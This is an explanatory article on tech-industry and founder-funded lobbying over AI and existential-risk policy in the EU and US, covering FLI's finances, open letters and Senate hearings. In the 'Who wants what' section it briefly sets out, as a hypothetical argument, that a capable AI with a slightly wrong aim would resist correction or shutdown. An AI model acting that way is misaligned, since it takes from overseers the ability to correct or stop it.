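# Tech-industry influence on AI and existential-risk policy in the EU and US governments

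## How AI law is made in Brussels and Washington, and what counts as influence

Technology founders, AI companies, investors and the advocacy groups that some of them finance try to shape how governments regulate artificial intelligence. Part of this effort concerns existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The European Union adopted a general law on AI, the AI Act, in 2024. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI statute in December 2026. American lobbying on AI is therefore spread across Congress, the White House, federal agencies, state legislatures and election campaigns.

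### The EU: from the Commission's draft to the AI Office

Most EU laws go through the ordinary legislative procedure. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a proposal and sends it to the European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council of the EU, which represents the governments of the member states. Both can amend the proposal, and it becomes law only if they adopt the same text. This can take up to three readings, but more than 85% of laws pass by the start of the second reading, according to the Council's *The ordinary legislative procedure*.

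Outside groups have a great deal to gain from influencing a law before the Commission publishes its proposal. Officials are still deciding which problem the law should address and whom it should cover, and they consult companies, associations and researchers as they draft. Political scientists call influence at this stage agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials take up, as distinct from what they decide about them. The Commission published its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes the proposal as treating AI mainly as a matter of product safety and sorting its uses by level of risk. Models without a specific intended use, such as the one behind ChatGPT, fit badly into that scheme, and how to treat them became one of the most disputed points of the later negotiations.

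In the Council, a working party of national experts handles the technical detail, and the member states' ambassadors, meeting as a committee called Coreper, handle the politically sensitive points. A company's best contact at this stage may be a ministry in its home capital. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, warned that counting only the lobbyists in the EU's own registers misses this national lobbying. In Parliament, a committee does the work, and one of its members, the rapporteur, steers the text and later leads the negotiating team. The other political groups appoint shadow rapporteurs to follow the file. Any of these people can table an amendment that an outsider wrote, and some groups try to influence who becomes rapporteur. Parliament adopted its version of the AI Act on 14 June 2023, a little over six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

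The Parliament, the Council and the Commission then settle the final text in trilogue, a closed negotiation over their competing versions. The EU treaties do not mention trilogues, which grew out of informal meetings in the 1990s. *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025), a briefing from Parliament's research service, describes a working document with four columns. Three hold the institutions' positions, and the fourth holds the compromise, which the negotiators revise as they go. The institutions held 973 trilogue meetings between 2019 and 2024. Members of Parliament can in principle still amend the deal afterwards, but an amendment would reopen negotiations, and most deals pass without substantial change.

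A small number of people decide, late in the process, on a text that the public usually cannot see. Outsiders need to know what is in the fourth column to offer wording that fits the current draft rather than an outdated one. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from technology, wrote a position paper for this stage of the AI Act, with recommendations on its definitions. Researchers also have trouble getting access to the texts. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry in October 2023 and found that the Council and the Commission still apply the exceptions to public access too broadly, so a change that a lobby obtained in trilogue may leave no public record.

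The trilogue on the AI Act ended on 8 December 2023, after a session that lasted 36 hours, according to Gstrein and colleagues. Parliament approved the result in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council approved it in May.

Lobbying continues after adoption, because the Act leaves much of its detail to the people who apply it. The Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into many products. Providers of the most capable models have extra duties, because the Act attributes to those models a "systemic risk", a large-scale risk specific to them. The AI Office, a part of the Commission, supervises both groups. A voluntary code of practice sets out how providers can meet their duties, and its drafting gave outside groups another text to try to influence. Guidelines give them a further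 chance to do so. When a ban on "nudification" apps took effect in December 2026, the Commission invited comments on its draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A few days earlier, the unit that evaluates the models had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Opponents of a law can still get it changed after it is adopted.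 An amending law of July 2026 postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (The Legal 500, 2026, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*).

### The United States: five places to lobby

To become federal law, a bill must pass the House of Representatives and the Senate with identical text and then get the president's signature. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Bills begin in committees, where most go no further, and in the Senate most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. Lobbying to block a law is therefore easier than lobbying to pass one.

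Members of Congress and their staff circulate drafts early, and lobbyists comment on them or supply their own wording. In June 2026 two House members wrote a discussion draft, and a safety group objected to it while it was still a draft (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Lobbyists also try to attach their clauses to larger bills that Congress is likely to pass. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws until the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In late 2026 supporters of tighter controls on chip exports were trying to attach them to the annual defence bill (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

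The president can move faster alone by issuing executive orders, which instruct federal agencies and need no vote. But the next president can revoke an order, and it cannot create powers that Congress has not granted. Access to a few White House advisers matters more here than support in any committee. On 11 December 2025, the president ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Whether a president can displace those laws himself is disputed. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties organisation, says he cannot, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

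Agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) write rules and policy statements within the authority Congress gives them. They normally publish a draft and collect comments. On 1 July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a statement about when federal law overrides state AI laws, and EPIC filed its objections on 31 July. Written comments leave a dated public record of who asked for what, unlike phone calls to the White House.

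State legislatures pass far more AI law than Congress. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. This is why the industry is interested in federal preemption, the displacement of state laws by federal law. The White House can also press a state directly. In February 2026 it wrote to a leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill on frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. The bill then died in that chamber. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) credits the administration with helping to stop it, while Keith writes that the sponsor withdrew it himself. The two accounts are compatible, and neither establishes what would have happened to the bill without the letter.

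Elections change the people a lobbyist has to persuade. US law limits what a donor may give to a candidate, but a super PAC, a type of political committee, may raise and spend unlimited sums on a campaign as long as it gives nothing to the candidates and does not coordinate its spending with them. In November 2026 Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress. Sixteen days later a lawmaker who had co-written the main House bill on frontier AI outlined a revision that would leave stricter state laws in force.

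### Who wants what

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is one of a small number of groups that fear an AI catastrophe and want binding limits on the most capable models. Founders of technology companies have paid for much of these groups' work. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn also co-founded FLI.

The argument that AI poses an existential risk starts with companies trying to build systems that outperform people at most intellectual work, including designing better AI. Developers train these systems on data instead of programming their behaviour line by line, and nobody has a reliable way to confirm that a trained system will pursue the aims its developers intended. According to this argument, a very capable system with a slightly wrong aim would tend to resist correction or shutdown, since either would keep it from reaching that aim. Competition adds to the danger because a company that stops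 to test can fall behind its rivals. Some founders worry as much about misuse, such as a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen. Critics doubt several of these steps, especially the one from great capability to a drive for control, and some think that talk of extinction distracts officials from harm AI already causes.

The AI companies' positions are harder to determine. Their executives have called for regulation, and some may mean it. Yet Wei, Ezell and colleagues note in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* that many firms that back rules for general-purpose AI in public are much less supportive in private. The demands of the companies' trade associations are easier to document. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, wants one "harmonized national approach" in place of differing state requirements. A founder's fears can also conflict with his company's interests. Elon Musk has warned for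 years that AI could destroy humanity, but his company xAI has sued over Colorado's AI law.

Some investors oppose most AI-specific rules. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced in 2023 that it would fund candidates who shared its view of technology regulation and work against those who did not. European start-ups such as Mistral, a French developer of AI models, have asked for lighter regulatory obligations. Lobbyists in Europe also appeal to governments' wish for a strong local AI industry.

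A last camp, which includes EPIC, worries about harms AI causes now, such as discrimination, surveillance and the misuse of personal data. During the drafting of the AI Act, civil-society groups and some academics objected that the Act, as a product-safety law, paid too little attention to fundamental rights. These groups may side with FLI against the companies on a given clause, but they also compete with it for officials' attention, since hearings on extinction leave a committee less time for issues like facial recognition.

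### Access, agreement, traceable change, and the difference a lobby made

Dür, following earlier political science, defines influence as a causal relation between what someone wants from a decision and the decision itself. Reports about lobbying often offer evidence of something weaker.

A hypothetical parliament is writing a clause on how developers must test their AI models. The options range from 0, where companies test their own models as they see fit, to 10, where an outside auditor must test every model before release. A safety group asks for 10 and a trade association asks for 0. The final law is a 6, which requires outside audits only for models that cost more than a certain sum to train.

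The drafter's diary shows that she met the association twenty times and the safety group four times. This access is a fair measure of each group's effort and of her willingness to hear from it, but it doesn't show whether either group influenced the clause. Groups also lobby to impress their own members, as Dür points out, and a group that officials are already anxious not to offend may hardly need to lobby at all.

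The next measure, which researchers call preference attainment, is the distance between each demand and the final text. The safety group's demand was 4 points from the final text and the association's was 6, so the safety group seems to have done better. This measure works even where all the lobbying was secret. But it tends to overstate influence, because the drafter may have promised audits to her voters before she met anyone, in which case the match is a coincidence.

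A change in the text that a researcher can trace to a lobby is better evidence. Suppose the safety group's paper defined an independent auditor as one who had earned nothing from the developer for three years. Two weeks later the drafter's amendment used the same words, and an email from her office thanked the group. Suppose also that the exemption for cheaper models entered the draft a week after the association, seeing that it would not get 0, asked for exactly that exemption. Tracing the steps from demand to text is called process-tracing, and it errs in the opposite direction, by understating influence. Where meetings were closed and no email survives, a researcher may mistake missing evidence for an absence of influence. Interviews fill such gaps badly, because lobbyists have reasons to exaggerate their effect and officials have reasons to deny it.

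Even a perfect trace doesn't show what the clause would have been without the lobbying. In an invented case, we can stipulate that the law would have landed on 5 without the safety group, because several governments wanted audits anyway, and on 9 without the association. The group then moved it by 1 point and the association by 3. The association had three times the effect, although it ended further from what it wanted. Its staff would probably describe the result as a defeat, and a newspaper that compared demands with the final text would agree.

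A group's measured success also depends on the fallback, which is what happens if no law passes. If the talks had collapsed, companies would have gone on testing themselves, which is 0 on the scale. Measured from there, the safety group gained 6 points and the association lost 6, although their distances from the final text, 4 and 6, made them look almost equally successful. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014), a study of interest groups, found that in real research, assessments of a group's success differ depending on whether they take the fallback into account.

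Researchers can't rerun a negotiation without one of the lobbies, so they usually compare the outcome with earlier drafts, officials' positions before the lobbying began, or similar laws in places where the lobby was absent. Some of these comparisons don't detect agenda-setting. If the association had won its exemption before the first draft appeared, it would have had no reason to lobby afterwards, and a researcher who started with the published proposal would have found almost no change to explain.

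### When influence becomes capture

Regulatory capture is narrower than influence. In their interview study of US AI policy, Wei and colleagues define it as a policy outcome that is against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. Much industry influence doesn't meet that definition, and some of it is useful because companies know things about their models that officials don't.

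The association exerted influence when it obtained the exemption for cheaper models. Whether this was also capture depends on whether any of those models turn out to be dangerous. If none can do serious harm, the exemption simply spares small firms a pointless expense.

The economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account of regulatory capture concerns rules that are too strict. Established firms may welcome a licence or a costly audit because newcomers cannot afford it. Later scholars added the opposite case, where an industry obtains a weak rule, a convenient exemption, lax enforcement or no rule at all. People make both accusations about AI. Opponents of safety laws say that the leading developers want regulation as a barrier against start-ups and open-source rivals, while supporters say that the same developers are weakening those laws. Wei and colleagues question whether some of these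 accusations are sincere, particularly when a company that accuses others of capture would itself profit from the rule's defeat.

The definition also fits founder-funded nonprofits awkwardly. A group like FLI sells no AI, so a bad law it brought about would count as capture only if a donor's commercial interest lay behind its demand. Every charge of capture also depends on a view of the public interest, which here depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. Two people can agree on every fact about who lobbied for an audit clause and still disagree about whether it harmed the public, because one puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in ten and the other puts it at zero.

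## Technology founders' donations and the groups they pay for

Five people founded FLI in March 2014: Jaan Tallinn, the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna and the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark, who is married to Tegmark. The same five still make up its board. In January 2015 Elon Musk pledged $10 million for research on keeping AI safe, and FLI gave academics about $7 million for 37 projects in a first round of grants. FLI itself stayed very small, and reported no salaries before 2021 in the tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*. It received $2 million to $3.5 million a year in donations from 2015 to 2019, $481,825 in 2020 and $670.5 million in 2021.

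### Turning tokens into dollars

Almost all of that came from Vitalik Buterin, a programmer who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. The makers of Shiba Inu, a coin that began as a joke about a dog, had sent him half the supply to promote the coin, according to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety*. In 2021 he gave large amounts of it away. He sent an Indian Covid relief fund over 50 trillion Shiba Inu coins and some similar tokens, together worth an estimated $1.2 billion (McGregor, Lau and Mukherji, 2021, *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India’s COVID-19 crisis?*). FLI recorded the donation it received at $665.8 million.

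Figures like these come from multiplying the number of tokens by the market price around the day of the gift, and accounting rules require nonprofits to record donated assets at that kind of value. Nobody could have sold so many tokens at that price, which holds for the amounts people trade on an ordinary day. A seller with trillions of tokens soon runs out of buyers at that price and has to accept less from the next ones.

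FLI reported a loss of $123.6 million on the assets it sold in 2021 and ended the year with $537.1 million. Buterin has said that FLI realised about $500 million from his tokens, which roughly fits those filings. In 2022 FLI lost a further $150.8 million on its investments, according to Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position*. Together, the two years' losses equal about two-fifths of the $665.8 million FLI had booked, so that figure greatly overstates the money it had to spend on AI policy.

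### Where the money went

FLI then gave most of the remainder away. It made $372.7 million in grants in 2022 and ended the year with $11.6 million. About half of the grant money went to two new organisations close to FLI. The profile *Future of Life Institute* on Kindora, a database of grantmakers, lists $162.6 million to establish the Lightcone Foundation and $25 million for the Future of Life Foundation. Kindora dates both grants to 2025, which can't be right, because FLI's grants that year totalled $26.7 million. Lightcone's tax filing for 2022, as summarised on the nonprofit database Siviq, already shows revenue of $163.3 million.

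Tegmark leads Lightcone, which mainly makes grants, and Aguirre sits on its board. Lightcone gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) $45.2 million in 2025, or 99% of FLI's revenue, according to FLI's *Financial Statements*. Other donors gave less than $37,000 in total.

This arrangement explains why some figures for FLI's income appear to conflict. The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) gives its income for the year as about $85,000, but its *2024 FLI Audited Financials* show contributions of $21.1 million. Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation* lists a $21.05 million grant from Lightcone to FLI under 2026, though the payment was almost certainly made in 2024. Subtracting that grant from the contributions leaves about $87,000. FLI evidently treats Lightcone's payments as withdrawals from its own endowment, whereas the audited accounts treat them as gifts from a separate body.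 The same seems to have happened in 2023. FLI gave its income for that year as $624,714, a figure that InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* repeats, but FLI's tax filing shows exactly $4.25 million more in contributions.

Both treatments are defensible, but the second can mislead someone who looks FLI up in a register of lobbyists. FLI's entry in the German register (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026) names only one donor, Lightcone, with an unrestricted gift of about €38.46 million, and doesn't mention Buterin.

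FLI spent $46.2 million in 2025, up from $17.4 million the year before. Its largest expense was $26.7 million in grants to other organisations. It also spent $5.8 million on marketing and communications and $5.0 million on payroll. Lightcone held $147.7 million at the end of 2022, so it cannot pay out $45 million a year for long unless its investments do well or someone else contributes.

Some grants from the Future of Life Institute pay for other groups' policy work. In 2024 it gave $1.5 million to the Federation of American Scientists for a project on AI and global dangers such as nuclear war, $1.85 million to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, and $250,000 to Encode, a youth group that campaigns on AI. The institute's *2025 Grants* includes support for "Unmasking AI", a project on the relationship between large technology companies and governments. One aim of the project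 is to change regulation.

These grants make it harder to count how many groups independently support a law. Encode and FLI campaigned together against deepfakes in 2024, as part of what FLI called a "diverse, bipartisan network of allies". Encode may well have held the same view without the grant, but a legislator who hears from both groups should know that FLI helps fund Encode.

### What US tax law lets them spend on lobbying

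FLI is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, so American donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. That status also bars it from supporting or opposing candidates for office and from making lobbying a substantial part of its activities. Because "substantial" is vague, the law lets most charities choose a fixed formula instead. Under the formula, a charity's lobbying limit is 20% of the first $500,000 of its charitable spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to $1 million a year. A charity reaches that maximum when its charitable spending is $17 million. FLI's spending was about that high in 2024, so under the formula its growth since then would add almost nothing to the amount it could spend on lobbying.

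The law defines lobbying narrowly, so a charity can spend more than the limit on trying to influence policy. A charity lobbies when it tells legislators or their staff its view of a particular bill, or when it tells the public its view of a bill and urges people to contact their legislators. It may spend no more than a quarter of the limit on these appeals to the public. Advising an agency on a regulation doesn't count as lobbying, and neither does running an advertisement that warns of AI in general and mentions no bill. FLI could therefore spend $5.3 million on policy research, outreach and advocacy in 2024 without necessarily breaking a $1 million limit.

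An advocacy organisation under section 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit if the lobbying serves its stated purpose, and may take part in elections if that isn't its main activity. Its donors get no tax deduction, but it doesn't have to publish their names. A charity can set up such an affiliate and share staff and offices with it if each pays its own costs. Any money the charity gives the affiliate for lobbying still counts towards the charity's own lobbying limit. FLI shares costs with several sister organisations, including Future of Life Action and Research, which owed it only $2,883 at the end of 2025.

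Founders and companies that want to spend more on politics can give directly to a 501(c)(4). One such group, Public First Action, campaigns for AI safeguards and runs political committees. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, including $20 million from Anthropic. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticises the group for using a legal form that obscures its donors while calling for openness from AI developers.

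### Buterin's break with FLI

In March 2026 Buterin distanced himself from FLI's political work. He wrote on X that his gift didn't mean he agreed with the group's current stance on AI, CryptoPotato reported. His worry was that large-scale political campaigning on AI could end in authoritarianism, or provoke a backlash around the world, if states and companies began competing to control AI.

Buterin's concern has some merit, because a government that can reliably stop a dangerous AI project needs the power to inspect data centres and shut them down, and it could also use that power to keep the technology for itself. Excluded countries and companies would have good reason to resist. But power can also become concentrated without rules, since a handful of companies already own the most capable models. FLI claims to share the concern. "Avoiding concentration of power" is one of the five principles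 in a declaration it organised in the same month as Buterin's post. Buterin and FLI seem to disagree mainly about whether a political campaign can get rules on AI without also creating the authority he fears.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) describes Buterin's gift as unconditional. Its *Finances* calls him its largest donor by far and says that he has "no formal or informal role in our decision-making". His post is good evidence of this. He paid for FLI's expansion and then objected to what FLI did with it, but the money was no longer his, so he could do little except object publicly. FLI's spending had meanwhile nearly tripled in a year.

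### Moskovitz, Tuna and Tallinn

The other large source of founders' money is Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana, and his wife Cari Tuna, a former journalist. For years they gave mainly through Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, while it was trying to attract other donors. It has close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that seeks to do the most good per dollar. It has directed more than $4 billion to causes including AI, global health, animal welfare and pandemic prevention.

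Open Philanthropy's AI policy money has mostly funded experts. In 2019 it gave $55 million to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which advises US policymakers on AI and national security. In 2023 it gave more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity to the RAND Corporation, a research institute that has worked for the US government since the 1940s. It also pays for fellowships that place specialists in government offices. An official may read a report from one of these institutions without knowing or caring who financed it, and the people who wrote it may never have lobbied for anything. This money is therefore much harder to connect to a clause in a law than a lobbyist's fee is.

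Tallinn gives on a smaller scale, partly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund asks several recommenders to assess applicants, and a computer program combines their assessments into proposed grants, but the donor makes the final choice. In 2020 Tallinn pledged to give an annual amount tied to the price of Ethereum's currency, so his grantees, like FLI, depend to some extent on the crypto market. He reported $51 million in grants for 2024, when the pledge required $42 million. Much of this goes to research and to building up organisations, so not all of it counts as policy spending.

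### How the lobbying budgets compare

FLI's declared lobbying costs are tiny compared with those of the large technology companies. The figures below come from disclosure systems with different rules, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

| Who | Where | Declared spending | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI | Brussels | about €447,000 | one annual entry | FLI's own estimate for the EU Transparency Register |
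| FLI | Washington | about $450,000 | all filings to March 2026 | lobbying filings, with the law firm Dentons as its lobbyist |
| FLI | Berlin | €0 | 2025 | FLI's own declaration to the German register |
| 733 digital companies and associations | Brussels | €151 million | latest annual entries as of 2025 | sum of their own declarations |
| Meta | Brussels | about €10 million | latest annual entry as of 2025 | Meta's own declaration |
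| Meta | Washington | about $26 million | 2025 | quarterly federal lobbying reports |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Washington | about $3 million each | 2025 | quarterly federal lobbying reports |

The total for FLI in Washington comes from congress.wiki's *Future of Life Institute*. The total for the digital industry in Brussels comes from Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying. Meta's declared costs in Brussels were about 22 times FLI's. In Washington, Meta spent more in an average week of 2025 than FLI reported in its filings over several years.

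A fairer comparison would narrow this gap. Meta lobbies on privacy, competition, taxes and child safety as well as AI, and nobody outside the company can say how much of the $26 million concerned AI. The figure for the whole digital industry also includes an unknown amount of spending on other issues, and it probably counts some money twice, since companies pay fees to associations that also declare their spending.

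The declarations on both sides also leave out a lot. Federal lobbying reports don't cover lobbying in the states, most advertising, or grants to research institutes. In 2025 alone, FLI spent about thirteen times as much on marketing and communications as the total reported in its Washington lobbying filings. Its German entry lists three people who lobby for it directly, including Tegmark, but reports the cost of their work as zero.

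Comparing FLI's whole budget for 2025, $46.2 million, with Meta's declared lobbying in both capitals, less than $40 million, makes the safety groups look misleadingly rich. More than half of FLI's budget went on grants to other organisations, while Meta's figure leaves out its own grants, advertising and legal work. Quoting only FLI's €447,000, however, understates founders' spending on AI policy. Industry clearly has more money for direct lobbying. Whether it also spends more on persuasion about AI in the broader sense is uncertain, because the companies don't publish the figures needed to tell.

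### Whether donors direct the groups they fund

A founder who pays for an advocacy group doesn't necessarily decide what it says, as Buterin's case shows. FLI also turns down money from large technology companies and from any company trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The companies it names include Anthropic and SpaceXAI, which is run by Musk, whose pledge paid for FLI's first grants.

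Other donors have kept more control. When Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, got a seat on OpenAI's board. In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, stopped supporting several fields, and groups that had relied on it had to find other funders. Moskovitz said at the time that, besides the money, he was concerned that controversial grants took up his attention and hurt his reputation. A group that depends on one donor from year to year knows it can lose its funding this way, and may avoid positions it expects the donor to dislike even if the donor never says anything.

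Tallinn has a more direct role at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), as both a past donor and one of its five directors. FLI acknowledges that he takes part in its decisions, under the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other directors, and says that no other donor influences its positions. Lightcone is almost its only source of income, so FLI has little need to please donors. Its leaders answer mainly to themselves, and some have a financial interest in the arrangement. In 2025, FLI paid one director $470,826 in salary and another $333,185 in consulting fees.

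Donors probably have most of their effect when they choose whom to fund. A founder who picks a group that already agrees with him never has to instruct it, and the group can truthfully say that nobody told it what to think. His money still lets it do more advocacy. FLI spent $468,809 in the year before Buterin's gift, about 1% of its 2025 budget. Without him, it would surely have kept arguing for strict rules, but it could hardly have afforded offices in Brussels and Washington.

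Several donors also have money in the companies that these rules would bind. Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind, now part of Google, and in 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round, in which Moskovitz also invested. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and joined the company in 2025. That year, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. The company's critics often cite such ties as evidence that the safety movement serves Anthropic's business.

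The donors' financial ties to AI companies could give them reason to support some rules and oppose others. An audit requirement too expensive for start-ups might well raise the value of Tallinn's Anthropic shares. The ban FLI wants on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, would probably lower it, because Anthropic is one of the companies that would have to stop.

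## Open letters, public campaigns and hearings

The ban that FLI wants would need legislation, so a legislature would first have to take up the subject. Officials always have more problems than they have time for, but a public warning can make one of them more pressing by prompting journalists to ask what officials intend to do about it. Well-known signatories also make it respectable for a politician to repeat a claim that might sound eccentric coming from her alone, and they are obvious choices for committee witnesses. But an official who takes up a warning can use it to promote plans of her own, which may have little to do with what the signatories wanted.

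### The request for a six-month pause

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that FLI published in March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't agree to one quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety rules strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

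The letter also made less drastic requests of policymakers, including a regulator dedicated to AI, tracking of the most capable systems and of large concentrations of computing power, outside audits, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. A legislature could act on any of these without stopping AI development.

Fortune (2023) reported that early signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also signed. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) eventually listed 31,810 signatures on its page. The total is a poor measure of support, because the letter leaked before its release and someone added the names of people who had not signed it. FLI (2023) said that it had since improved its checks and that the names at the top of the list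 were genuine. It also acknowledged that some signatories disagreed with parts of the letter.

No laboratory paused. Musk went on to found xAI, a competitor to the companies he had asked to stop.

In April, twelve members of the European Parliament answered the letter with *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023). They included both rapporteurs for the AI Act and several shadow rapporteurs, who were negotiating Parliament's version of the law. They shared some of the letter's concerns, but rejected its "more alarmist statements" and did not endorse the pause. They agreed with what they called its core message, that powerful AI needed "significant political attention". They promised rules in the AI Act for foundation models, the large models that developers can adapt to many purposes. They also asked Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, and President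 Biden to convene a world summit on AI.

The members' response can be traced to FLI's letter, since they named it and explained what they thought of it, but it is weaker evidence that the letter changed their plans. They wrote that the rapid improvement of AI and the public's new access to it had made them reflect on their work. The Next Web noted that the AI Act had already been in draft for nearly two years and that a parliamentary committee hoped to agree its position by 26 April. The members would have had to decide what to do about models like GPT-4 that spring even if FLI had published nothing. The letter gave them a public occasion to announce their decision, but whether it affected the text of the Act is a separate question.

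### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists. No leader of Meta had signed. The center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, which avoided FLI's earlier problem with false names.

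The sentence contains no demand, so an executive could sign it without promising to delay a product or accept an audit, which probably helps explain why three heads of leading laboratories did. A headline in the Los Angeles Times (2023) raised the possibility that it was a marketing ploy, and a company that calls its technology dangerous enough to end humanity does also advertise how powerful it is. But marketing doesn't explain why many academics signed, and an executive who wanted only publicity would be taking a risk by inviting governments to treat the company's product like a nuclear weapon.

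Because the sentence contained no demand, it was also easy for politicians to quote. Von der Leyen (2023) read it out in full in her yearly State of the Union speech to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023, three and a half months after a small American nonprofit published it. She attributed it to hundreds of leading developers, academics and experts. This is the clearest case in either capital of an official repeating a campaign's words.

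Her next proposals had much less to do with extinction. She urged Parliament and the Council to adopt the AI Act as soon as possible, but she had already promised a law on AI before she took office. She also announced that AI start-ups could use Europe's supercomputers to train their models. That would be a strange response if she considered AI a risk on the scale of nuclear war. Her proposal for a global panel on AI's risks and benefits, modelled on the one that summarises climate science for governments, fits the warning better, but she presented it as building on the Hiroshima Process, which the G7 countries had already begun.

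Von der Leyen seems to have used the sentence mainly to add urgency to an existing programme, but a head of government could by then discuss extinction without embarrassment. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public judges such risks, notes that the subject had also reached the White House and 10 Downing Street before Britain held an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November.

### Hearings and closed forums in the Senate

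On 16 May 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement, a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee held the first of six hearings on the oversight of AI. Its chair, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, began by playing a clone of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. He invited two executives, Altman and IBM's Christina Montgomery, and Gary Marcus, a retired psychology professor who often criticises AI companies' claims.

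In the transcript of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Blumenthal praised Altman for calling attention to AI's pitfalls as well as its promise, "and that's the reason why we wanted you to be here today". This is unusually direct evidence of a public warning leading to access, although Altman would have been an obvious witness even without the warnings because he ran the company behind ChatGPT.

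FLI had a smaller role in the proceedings. Blumenthal entered a three-page FLI memorandum into the record, along with submissions from seven other groups and individuals. One of these, a report by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, is more than 1,200 pages long, so a document's inclusion in the record is not evidence that any senator read it.

ChatGPT and regret over social media explain the hearing at least as well as FLI's letter does. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said the hearing could not have happened a year earlier because the technology had not "burst into public consciousness". Blumenthal said Congress had failed to act in time on social media and should not repeat the mistake. He listed harms such as disinformation, housing discrimination and voice-cloning fraud, and said the loss of millions of jobs was perhaps his biggest nightmare.

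Altman told the senators that government intervention "will be critical" to reducing the risks of increasingly powerful systems (O'Brien, 2023, *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate 'increasingly powerful' A.I. systems*). According to the law firm Pillsbury, he discussed an agency that would license AI programs, and four senators from both parties supported the idea of a federal AI agency. Montgomery opposed a dedicated regulator. The news outlet Cheddar reported that she asked for "precision regulation", by which IBM meant rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. Congress has not created such an agency.

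*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026), a preprint, examines all six hearings to identify the beliefs about AI that senators and witnesses shared. Leach classified the 21 witnesses by profession and reviewed 15 hours of testimony from 2023 and 2024. She marked passages, usually about three lines long, and grouped them into themes.

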